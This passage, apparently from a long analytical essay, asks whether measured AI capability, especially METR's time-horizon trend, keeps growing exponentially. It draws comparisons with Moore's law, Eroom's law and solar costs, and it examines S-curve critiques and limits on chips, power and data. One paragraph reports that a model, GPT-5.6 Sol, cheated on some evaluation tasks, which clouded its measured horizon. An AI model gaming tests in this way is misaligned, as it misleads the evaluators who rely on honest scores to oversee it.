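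The chip industry also partly planned this regularity. A new generation of chips needs finer masks, new light-sensitive chemicals and better machines, which come from different companies. No company wants to invest in its part years before the others are ready. This is the waiting problem in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model of general-purpose technologies, and the American chip industry largely solved it with its road map. As The Technium describes, the Semiconductor Industry Association set out what each new generation would require and by what date. A chemical company could therefore work towards the same date as its customers.

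A road map can make progress steadier, because companies spend more when they fall behind it and have less reason to hurry when they are ahead. But this makes the steady rate weaker evidence of a law of technology. If companies adjust their spending to meet a forecast, the forecast holds partly because they can still afford the spending it requires.

Keeping pace with Moore's law came to require much more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that each doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also estimated that research productivity in the chip industry fell by about 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years (The Register, *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas*, 2017).

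If each doubling of chip density makes the next one harder, progress would have slowed had chipmakers stopped adding researchers. At two years per doubling, research productivity halves after about five doublings. With a fixed number of researchers, the next five doublings would have taken about 14 years instead of ten, and each one after that would have taken at least four years. A graph of chip density doesn't show whether the trend depended on adding researchers, because steady doubling produces the same straight line whether their number stays constant or grows 18-fold.

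*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), by contrast, concludes that effort is not important for the rate of progress. In its model, the rate depends largely on technical structure, such as how many other components are affected when an engineer changes one. The two results may be compatible. Technical structure could explain why chips improve faster than batteries, while chips could still need a growing number of researchers to keep improving at the same rate.

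A better objection to Bloom and colleagues is that chip companies may have hired more researchers because their sales grew, not because they needed them all. As the blog Nintil explains, Bloom and colleagues measure how much companies spent to get the usual progress, which may be more than they needed to spend. But waste alone is unlikely to explain an 18-fold increase in research effort in such a competitive industry. Moore's law therefore looks more like a regularity that depends on certain conditions, including research effort, than a law.

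### Airspeed, drugs and coal plants

The airspeed record followed its trend well for a long time before it stopped following it. According to figures in The Technium, the record doubled about every seven years from 1903 to 1953. This estimate uses only the first and last values, so starting in 1905, when the record was already 60 km/h, lengthens the doubling time to about 11 years.

Extending the slower trend from 1953 gives about 5,100 km/h for 1976, the year a Lockheed SR-71 set the air speed record of about 3,500 km/h. The forecast would have been too high by a factor of about 1.5 after 23 years, which is a small error by the standards of Farmer and Lafond's data. For 2026 the same line gives more than 100,000 km/h, but the 1976 record still stands. Although rockets go much faster than the SR-71, including them would mean changing the definition of the record to save the trend.

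In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. They suggested several causes, including that new drugs have to be better than a growing stock of cheap old ones and that regulators had become more cautious. This trend also seems to have ended, around 2010.

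New drugs became more expensive to develop even though drug companies' tools improved enormously in the same period. The cost of DNA sequencing, for example, fell faster than that of any other technology in Farmer and Lafond's data. Rapid progress in one step of a process is a poor guide to the cost of the final product if other steps get harder. A forecaster who expects AI to make drugs cheap has to explain why it would help with clinical trials and approval, not just with finding promising molecules.

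The comparison also makes Moore's law look less exceptional. Bloom and colleagues found that growth in chip density per researcher halved about every ten years, and Scannell and colleagues found that new drugs per dollar of research halved about every nine. The units differ, but both industries needed much more research to keep up their old pace. Chips look like a success and drugs like a failure partly because the usual graph for chips shows density alone, while the one for drugs divides output by research spending.

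Farmer and Lafond cite research showing that the cost of building coal plants fell for much of the twentieth century, then began rising around 1980. Even without this reversal, the price of coal would have limited how far the cost of electricity could fall. Coal accounts for about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and its price has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, so the electricity would still cost about 40% as much if everything else became free.

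A single trend line can also hide a slowdown. Berleant and colleagues found that the lifespan of spacecraft sent to other worlds doubled every seven years over the whole space age. For NASA's craft since the early 1990s, it doubled only every 17 years.

### Solar power

The energy forecasters whom Astral Codex Ten criticised made the opposite mistake and kept expecting the growth of solar power to slow. Farmer and Lafond compared a simple extrapolation with an International Energy Agency scenario that was meant to be favourable to renewable energy. The scenario had solar panels producing 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, whereas the extrapolation had solar power supplying 20% of all energy by 2027.

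Both forecasts now look wrong. Solar panels supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024 and their share was rising quickly, so they will probably reach 16% long before 2050. But solar power will clearly not supply a fifth of the world's energy next year. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. Experts were wrong to expect an immediate slowdown, but extrapolating the exponential trend also failed within about a dozen years.

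Solar prices followed their trend more closely. A watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation. From 1980 the price fell by about 10% a year. It rose for several years just before 2009, partly because materials became more expensive, but industry experts correctly expected the rise to be short-lived. A few years of rising prices were not enough to show that the trend had ended.

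Forecasters should still allow for a long interruption. Forecast margins are wide even for the cost of solar power, one of the steadiest trends in energy. Forecasting from 2013, Farmer and Lafond gave a probability of about 5% that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Nagy and colleagues expected electricity from household panels to cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents.

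### Which technologies get measured

The main weakness of the hindcasting studies is their choice of technologies. Nagy and colleagues used every series they could find with at least ten years of both cost and production figures, so a product that customers abandoned after four years could not be included. Lafond and colleagues admit that their sample is probably strongly biased, because it comes from learning curves that other researchers had chosen to publish. They blame such bias for the old rule of thumb that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production. In their own data, the fall ranges from 5% for wind turbines to almost 70% for isopropyl alcohol, a solvent, excluding cars and milk, for which they measured performance instead of cost.

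Farmer and Lafond introduced a further bias when they dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for not improving significantly. These included crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Leaving them out seems reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but Farmer and Lafond tested each complete series, including the years they were trying to forecast. A technology that improved for ten years and then lost its gains could therefore be dropped. They checked that their findings held when they randomly removed half the technologies, but this can't correct for the ones they had already dropped.

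Few of the technologies in the sample resemble AI, either. Of the 53, 39 are chemicals or metals such as PVC and aluminium, and only a handful are electronic. Many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis sharply raised the price of the industry's raw materials. Data from after the crisis would have shown whether the trends held when conditions changed.

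Researchers can also select the measure. Berleant and colleagues looked for a simple quantity "that shows a useful trend" in space exploration and settled on lifespan. Launch mass had shown little or no change. This is a sensible way to choose a measure of progress, but it makes finding a trend much less surprising.

Forecasts look less reliable when the technologies are chosen in advance. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the breakthroughs that MIT's *Technology Review* had predicted and found that its forecasts were poor. The magazine was picking promising ideas, not extending measured trends, so this doesn't contradict the hindcasts. It does suggest that many technologies fail before anyone has a cost series to analyse. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) estimates rates of improvement from patents, which exist for failed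 technologies as well as successful ones. But these estimates can't show whether a technology kept improving at the estimated rate.

Selection bias is a more serious problem for fusion power, which has no commercial plants yet, than for AI, which has years of measured progress and many paying customers. AI should be compared with technologies that had improved very quickly for about seven years, whatever happened to them afterwards. That group would include clock speeds in 1990 and airspeed in 1953, along with transistors and DNA sequencing. None of these studies chose its technologies this way, so their error margins are probably too narrow for AI.

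## Whether measured AI capability has grown at a constant rate

Other technologies are only a rough guide, so forecasters have to look at AI's own record. Most of the argument concerns one graph by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It shows the time horizon growing exponentially since 2019. The finding has held up against much criticism, but the doubling time has changed, and whether progress looks explosive or gradual depends partly on the unit of measurement.

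### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. People and AI systems attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks the results. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable time for a task, it usually asks an expert to estimate it.

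Each AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the system's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon a tenth of the 50% horizon. That model should complete half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, but reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take about 70 minutes.

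Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so the horizon does not measure how long a system can work alone. The even chance of success at the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an experienced employee would often need less time.

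### Three doubling times from one graph

The seven-month doubling time comes from Kwa and colleagues, who thought growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time in the new data depends heavily on the date at which the trend line starts.

| Line starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | One-month horizon |
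|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold | mid-2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The last column shows when the horizon would reach a month of work, or about 167 hours, if it grew at each rate from Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released that model in November 2025, and METR put its horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. The three dates differ by almost a year and a half, although they all come from the same graph.

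Changing the tasks also made the trend since 2023 steeper, even though the models were the same. The new set lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the slowest part of the record still depends on those three models' estimates from the older tasks.

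The starting date matters so much partly because horizons barely grew during 2023. On the new tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November version 3.6 minutes. Counting from the March version to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of about 151 days. Counting from the November version gives 116 days, because the later start leaves out the flat period.

### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

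In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, so every fitted curve was slightly too flat (METR 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). This had raised the estimated horizons of the strongest models and tended to lower those of the weakest. The correction cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, so the January doubling times were probably a little too short.

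Estimates for the strongest models are fragile for a related reason. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours after the correction. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though this improved the model's score. A few failures at very easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published also lowers the estimate, to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

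Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the line on the graph is too high, but its slope, and therefore the doubling time, is right. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times and to account for people who tried a task and failed. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR had, its recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need, and horizons would have grown faster than the graph shows.

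The bigger problem is that the test has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range that contained only 14 tasks in the original set. The January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those. None takes longer than 30 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that it could not measure reliably beyond that length. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long.

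In June METR did not settle on a single time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. At the 2019 rate, going from the lowest figure to the highest would take two and a half years.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new evaluation for METR on 20 November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Performance on tasks that need judgement lagged behind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none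 of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Exponential growth has therefore continued mainly on work that a program can check.

### Whether the pace broke in 2024

A structural break is a date at which the rate of a trend changes by more than chance would explain. METR's January figures suggest one but don't prove it. For the doubling time since 2023, METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days, which excludes the long-run figure of 197. That range accounts for chance in which tasks were sampled, but not in which companies released which models when. METR gives no range for the 89-day figure. With the old tasks, the range since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which is compatible with no change.

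The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar change with a different measure. Its Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score by estimating the tests' difficulty and the models' ability together. Epoch reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The two measures aren't fully independent, since they follow the same models and both involve tests that a computer can mark. But Epoch's index doesn't use METR's tasks or human completion times, so a flaw in those can't explain why the index sped up too.

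A break in or near 2024 is therefore likely, though nobody can date it precisely. Noise makes short periods hard to interpret. As *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes, METR's ranges for GPT-4 and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, overlap substantially even though the second model was obviously better. A break date found by searching the data also needs stronger evidence than one named in advance, because some date will always fit best.

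Since then, the pace of the best public models has been fairly steady. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch later estimated the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Poleg's *Old/New* reports that METR's results file, which by then covered 26 models, gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. That is almost the same as in January.

There may have been another break in October 2025, at least at Anthropic. METR's study of the company used Epoch's index and found that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no change of pace otherwise. The case for faster growth relies on unreleased models. A one-off jump would bring every later date in a forecast forward by the same amount, while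 a faster pace would bring distant dates forward by more. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*.

The claim that AI capability has doubled at a constant rate since 2019 is therefore probably false, because capability has grown faster than a constant rate would predict. This doesn't support predictions of a slowdown, but it is as much evidence against a law as a slowdown would be. A defender can still say that the rate has been constant since 2024, but that claim covers less than three years, and the defender chose the starting date after seeing the data.

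### The S-curve dispute

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support levelling off about as well as they support exponential growth. This is the Wharton School paper that Astral Codex Ten and others use as a cautionary tale. Ge and colleagues took METR's horizons for 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted the curve

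horizon = γ · σ(δ₁ · release date + δ₂)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the standard S-curve and γ is the ceiling. METR had tried this too and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025. After that date the horizon would still grow, but by fewer minutes each month.

Ge and colleagues' curve has a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But they chose the curve that minimises the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises the squared error in its logarithm. Suppose a curve is 20% too low for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, whose horizons on the old tasks were 5.4 and 138 minutes. It misses GPT-4 by about 1 minute and GPT-5 by about 28, so the GPT-5 miss counts about 650 times as much once the errors are squared. In logarithms, the two misses count equally because each is 20%.

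Measuring squared error in hours therefore makes the fit depend almost entirely on the last few models. Their horizons rose by roughly equal amounts over 2025, so the nearly straight middle of an S-curve fits them well. The early models, whose horizons went from seconds to minutes, barely affect the result. If the error is measured in logarithms instead, every doubling has the same weight, and a long series of doublings favours an exponential.

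Logarithms seem the better choice because METR's errors are proportional to the time horizons it estimates. Its range was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4's horizon and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5's, with the upper end about four times the lower in both cases. But the second range is 27 times as wide in minutes, so squared error in minutes gives the most weight to METR's least precise estimates. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two errors isn't fair, since each curve minimises a different one. They also tested their curves only on the data they had used to fit them.

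Their more interesting argument is about why growth might look exponential and then stop. They suppose that AI systems combine several technologies, such as a base model and training in step-by-step reasoning, and that overall capability is the product of these. If each technology follows an S-curve and the inflection points are α apart, then capability at time x is

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

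Ge and colleagues prove that when α is at least 2, f grows roughly like e^(kx) before time 0, keeps growing at a falling rate until the last inflection point, and then stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. Each technology adds 1 to the proportional growth rate while it is far below its own ceiling and nothing once it has levelled off. With three technologies, a doubling time that starts at four months lengthens to about six months when the first levels off and about twelve when the second does, and growth stops after the third levels off.

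The theorem shows that a plateau can follow a long period of near-exponential growth without much warning. But it doesn't fit what has happened since 2024. METR and Epoch both found that growth sped up, while the proportional growth rate of an S-curve, or of a product of S-curves, can only fall. In the model that Ge and colleagues actually fit to the data, reasoning multiplies the horizon only for models trained to reason, so growth can accelerate when reasoning is introduced. The model puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. It predicts a plateau soon afterwards unless there is another breakthrough.

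### What later models scored

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's old estimates were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so a curve with its inflection point in early June has a ceiling of about 200 minutes. On 19 December 2025, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper, dated 9 February 2026, leaves that model out. The omission may not have been decisive, because METR's range for Opus 4.5 started at 110 minutes, below that ceiling.

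The next results were much harder to reconcile with the curve. Later in February METR added Opus 4.6, with an estimate of about 12 hours after the March correction. METR also tried several other corrections that lower this estimate, but even the most severe combination reduces it only to about five hours, well above 200 minutes. Mythos Preview followed in May at 16 hours or more.

The version with two technologies did less badly because its forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026. But that trend also turned out too low. Doubling every seven months from just under three hours in November 2025 gives about six hours by July. Ge and colleagues were right that a good fit to an exponential doesn't show what comes next, but so far, extending METR's original trend has produced forecasts that were too low.

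METR objects that nobody can tell from the early part of an S-curve where it will level off. By the same reasoning, METR can't rule out that time horizons will level off just above the longest one it has measured.

### Lindy's law and the age of the trend

Scott Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten uses Lindy's law instead of fitting a curve. Under this rule, a trend that began in 2019 had a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within two years. The rule assumes that we observe a trend at a random point in its duration. Alexander illustrates this with two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and another that last erupted ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else should expect only the second to erupt within the hour.

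Alexander admits that the starting date of 2019 is somewhat arbitrary, and the evidence now suggests that the pace changed in or around 2024. Counted from April 2024, the trend was about 2.6 years old in November 2026, which gives a 2/(2.6 + 2), or 43%, chance of another change, in either direction, within two years. If Anthropic's progress did speed up in October 2025, the same calculation gives a chance of about 65% for that company.

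He also demands that anyone who predicts a slowdown either explain what drives AI progress or accept Lindy's law. Ge and colleagues offered an explanation, in which reasoning matures and nothing replaces it. Its weakness is that they don't estimate how likely a replacement is, leaving that question to people who know the field better.

### Why equal multiples are not equal progress

Both sides of the S-curve dispute take METR's horizons as given. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether a tenfold increase means the same thing everywhere on the scale. METR's curve implies that it does, because it assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time its human length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with

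log-odds of success = ability of the AI system − β · f(log of task length)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, and f is a flexible curve that can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others. They estimated f from METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and tested it by repeatedly holding back a fifth of the groups of similar tasks and predicting the results on those. Their estimates were more accurate than the best version of METR's curve on all 12 measures they tried, though for most individual AI systems the difference was too small to be sure of.

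They found that difficulty hardly rises as the time humans need for a task goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length. An AI system that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do 30-minute ones, but far more to get from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both steps are tenfold increases on METR's graph.

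This matters for the history of the trend because GPT-4 and its immediate successors had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's horizons differ most from METR's for these models, which include the starting points of the fast growth since 2023 and 2024. One might suspect that growth only looked faster because models were passing through a range of task lengths that was easy to cross.

Nguyen and Fithian's own results make that unlikely. When they plotted the estimated abilities instead of the horizons and rescaled them to fit METR's graph, the points nearly coincided with METR's (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The easy stretch does not inflate these abilities, so the faster growth is probably real. Because of its straight-line assumption, METR seems to have measured general ability at software tasks and reported it as a length of time. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute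 the exponential growth. But if something has grown steadily, it is more likely to be this ability than literal task length.

They add that nobody knows the shape of f beyond the present limit of about 30 hours. Difficulty might level off again for tasks that take between a week and a month, in which case horizons would rise quickly with little real progress. If difficulty instead rose more steeply, horizons would seem to stall while ability kept improving.

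### Explosive or gradual growth from the same data

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2026), which covers ordinary jobs, shows most clearly how much the unit matters. The researchers started from the US government's list of occupational tasks and kept those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They then had GPT-5 write short, self-contained examples of these tasks. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the models' answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

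Across all models, 60% of the answers met this standard, and 27% were better than an average worker's. The success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when tasks took ten times as long. In METR's data, the log-odds of success fall four times as steeply with task length. Mertens and colleagues call their pattern a "rising tide" because AI improves at tasks of all lengths at once. They contrast it with a "crashing wave", in which AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of one length after another.

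For the best models of each period, they estimate

log-odds of success = α + δ · release date − b · log₁₀(task length)

with b at about 0.27. Their results imply that δ is about 0.36 a year. We can turn this single number into two measures of speed. At a success rate p, the rate rises by δ · p · (1 − p) a year, which at 60% comes to almost 9 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues report 7.9 to 10 points, depending on task length. The other measure is how quickly the length of task can grow while the success rate stays the same. Its doubling time is 0.30 · b/δ, where 0.30 is the logarithm of 2, or about 2.7 months.

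| Time since spring 2024 | Success at a 1.5-hour task | Task length with 60% success |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 1.5 hours |
| 1 year | 68% | 33 hours |
| 2 years | 75% | about 700 hours |

Both columns come from the same equation with the same numbers, although the last entry lies far outside the data. In the middle column, an employer would see an assistant that gets somewhat more reliable each year, while the right-hand column shows task length growing very rapidly. Task length grows so quickly because the curve is so flat. When length hardly affects success, a small gain in reliability brings much longer tasks up to the same success rate. With METR's steeper slope and the same δ, the doubling time would be about 11 months, even though success at a 1.5-hour task would improve just as fast.

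Mertens and colleagues prefer the success rate for this reason, and their results for superior work (a rating of 9) support that choice. The failure rate for such work halves every 3.2 to 4.5 years, compared with every 2.2 to 2.8 years at the basic standard, even though its task-length doubling time of only 1.6 months seems to mean faster progress. Task length also depends on the level of success required. At 80% success, the best models' task length doubled just as quickly but never exceeded about five minutes during the study.

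The same equation can support either side of the dispute about S-curves, depending on the unit. The odds of success grow exponentially, by about 43% a year, so their logarithm grows in a straight line. The success rate follows an S-curve because it can't exceed 100%. A forecaster who says that growth is constant has to name the unit, because a rate that is constant in one unit usually isn't constant in another.

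The curve may be flat partly because of the study's design. Mertens and colleagues asked models for answers of no more than 700 words, and the tasks had to contain all the information needed. An answer that short probably can't replace a week of engineering, so the raters may have judged only the part of a long task that fits in that space. Raters also estimated the task lengths, mostly after reading the answers. Mertens and colleagues consider it implausible that errors in these estimates explain the whole difference from METR, because the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5. They think the more likely reason is that METR's tasks have definite right answers, while office work often does not.

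Records of work inside AI companies also suggest slower progress than METR's graph. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations from that graph with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. The length of task that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, but the data come from real tasks, which lack the tidy instructions of a test.

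Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will do most of the tasks in their survey acceptably 88 to 97% of the time, and better than an average worker 78 to 91% of the time. They regard this as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. They assume that the log-odds of success will keep rising at the same rate, and extend five quarters of data by more than four years. At that rate, the best models of late 2026 should succeed at about 79% of 1.5-hour tasks, so repeating the survey then would be a fair test of the projection.

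## Whether chips, power, data and money can keep growing

Mertens and colleagues call their projection for 2030 an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. In late 2026 computing power was still growing fast, and so were the chip supply and investment behind it. But the leading AI companies have kept up their pace partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and the firms that build data centres have kept up theirs by spending a larger share of their income, neither of which can continue for long.

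### Training compute and the size of clusters

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a rate of 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for the most notable AI models of all kinds. Developers achieved this growth mostly by connecting more chips. The largest clusters contain more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

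The main study of these limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone use in the 1980s (twofold) or genome sequencing after 2008 (3.3-fold). The study examined four possible constraints: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and latency (delay in moving and processing data during training). It concluded that developers could probably train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by 2030. Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, also forecast that growth would continue until then.

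The forecast has held up so far, but nobody outside the companies can check it properly. Companies have published little about their training runs since early 2025, so recent estimates rely on counts of chips and data centres. The largest training run Epoch lists is Grok 4's, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* considered a run 400 times larger feasible. Developers would reach that size in late 2029 if training runs grew fourfold a year, and in early 2032 if they grew 2.5-fold.

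The nearest limit is the share of the world's AI compute that the leading labs can take. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its compute grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute. If their share starts at 20% and they keep quadrupling while the world triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that they can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

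Growth in the world's supply has also slowed, with new capacity growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Growth in a single quarter can also differ sharply from the annual trend. For example, Broadcom doubled the compute in its shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Epoch AI's *AI scaling*).

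### Memory chips and electricity

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* attributes the 2025 shortage of AI chips to advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and to high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data. The factories that print processors were not the constraint. Memory rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63% by 2026. Ordinary memory also became scarce. In *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, the blogger Alderson shows the price of one type rising from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, and expects the shortage to ease only when new factories open in 2028.

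High prices give manufacturers a strong reason to expand, and they are doing so. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Chip designers are also finding ways around the memory shortage. Epoch's index of how much work AI agents can do on the available hardware grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The index accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. A memory shortage could slow growth for two or three years, but more factories would probably end the shortage.

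AI computing draws tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, about as much as New York state (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). OpenAI's computing grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, or about threefold a year. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that number were 12, growth would slow to about 2.5-fold a year. Utilities need time to connect such large loads, and local opposition can block a site even without national limits on data centres.

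The best argument that power won't cap AI's growth is that electricity is cheap compared with chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion and its yearly operating costs at $0.9 billion. Spread over five years, the up-front cost is $7.6 billion a year, so even if all operating costs doubled, the total would rise by about 11%. Data centre owners can therefore outbid most other users of electricity or pay for expensive generators. Money can't always speed up a grid connection, though, so power is more likely to delay particular sites than to cap AI's overall growth.

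### From human text to generated data

Under the usual rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, both should grow with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the amount of text developers need grows about 2.2-fold a year, or 56-fold over five years. People don't write new text nearly fast enough to keep up with that growth.

Developers can get around this limit by getting more out of the same text or by producing new data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite conflicting views of how much the first can help. Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage of text need not hold models back. Beren Millidge argues that most of this progress comes from improving the data, such as through better filtering and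 purpose-made examples. If he is right, a shortage of good data would also slow what researchers count as algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering gives a one-time boost, but that companies can keep producing data for the later stages of training, partly with help from AI.

Much of this new data comes from reinforcement learning, which companies could expand quickly because they had spent little on it before. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* suggests that this expansion explains why time horizons have grown much faster since 2024. It predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of compute spending.

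On this account, the boost sped up growth only temporarily, but the gain would remain after growth slowed. Doubling every 3.5 months for two years makes horizons about ten times longer than doubling every seven months would. That lead equals about two extra years of progress at the old rate.

METR's figures for public models did not clearly show such a slowdown by late 2026. A commenter on the post noticed that the 80% time horizon seemed to have returned to its older slope after OpenAI's o3 in 2025, but this is based on only a handful of models. The predicted slowdown could still appear by the end of 2027. If reinforcement learning was the cause, developers can make up for one scarce input by expanding another that they had neglected, but only once with each input.

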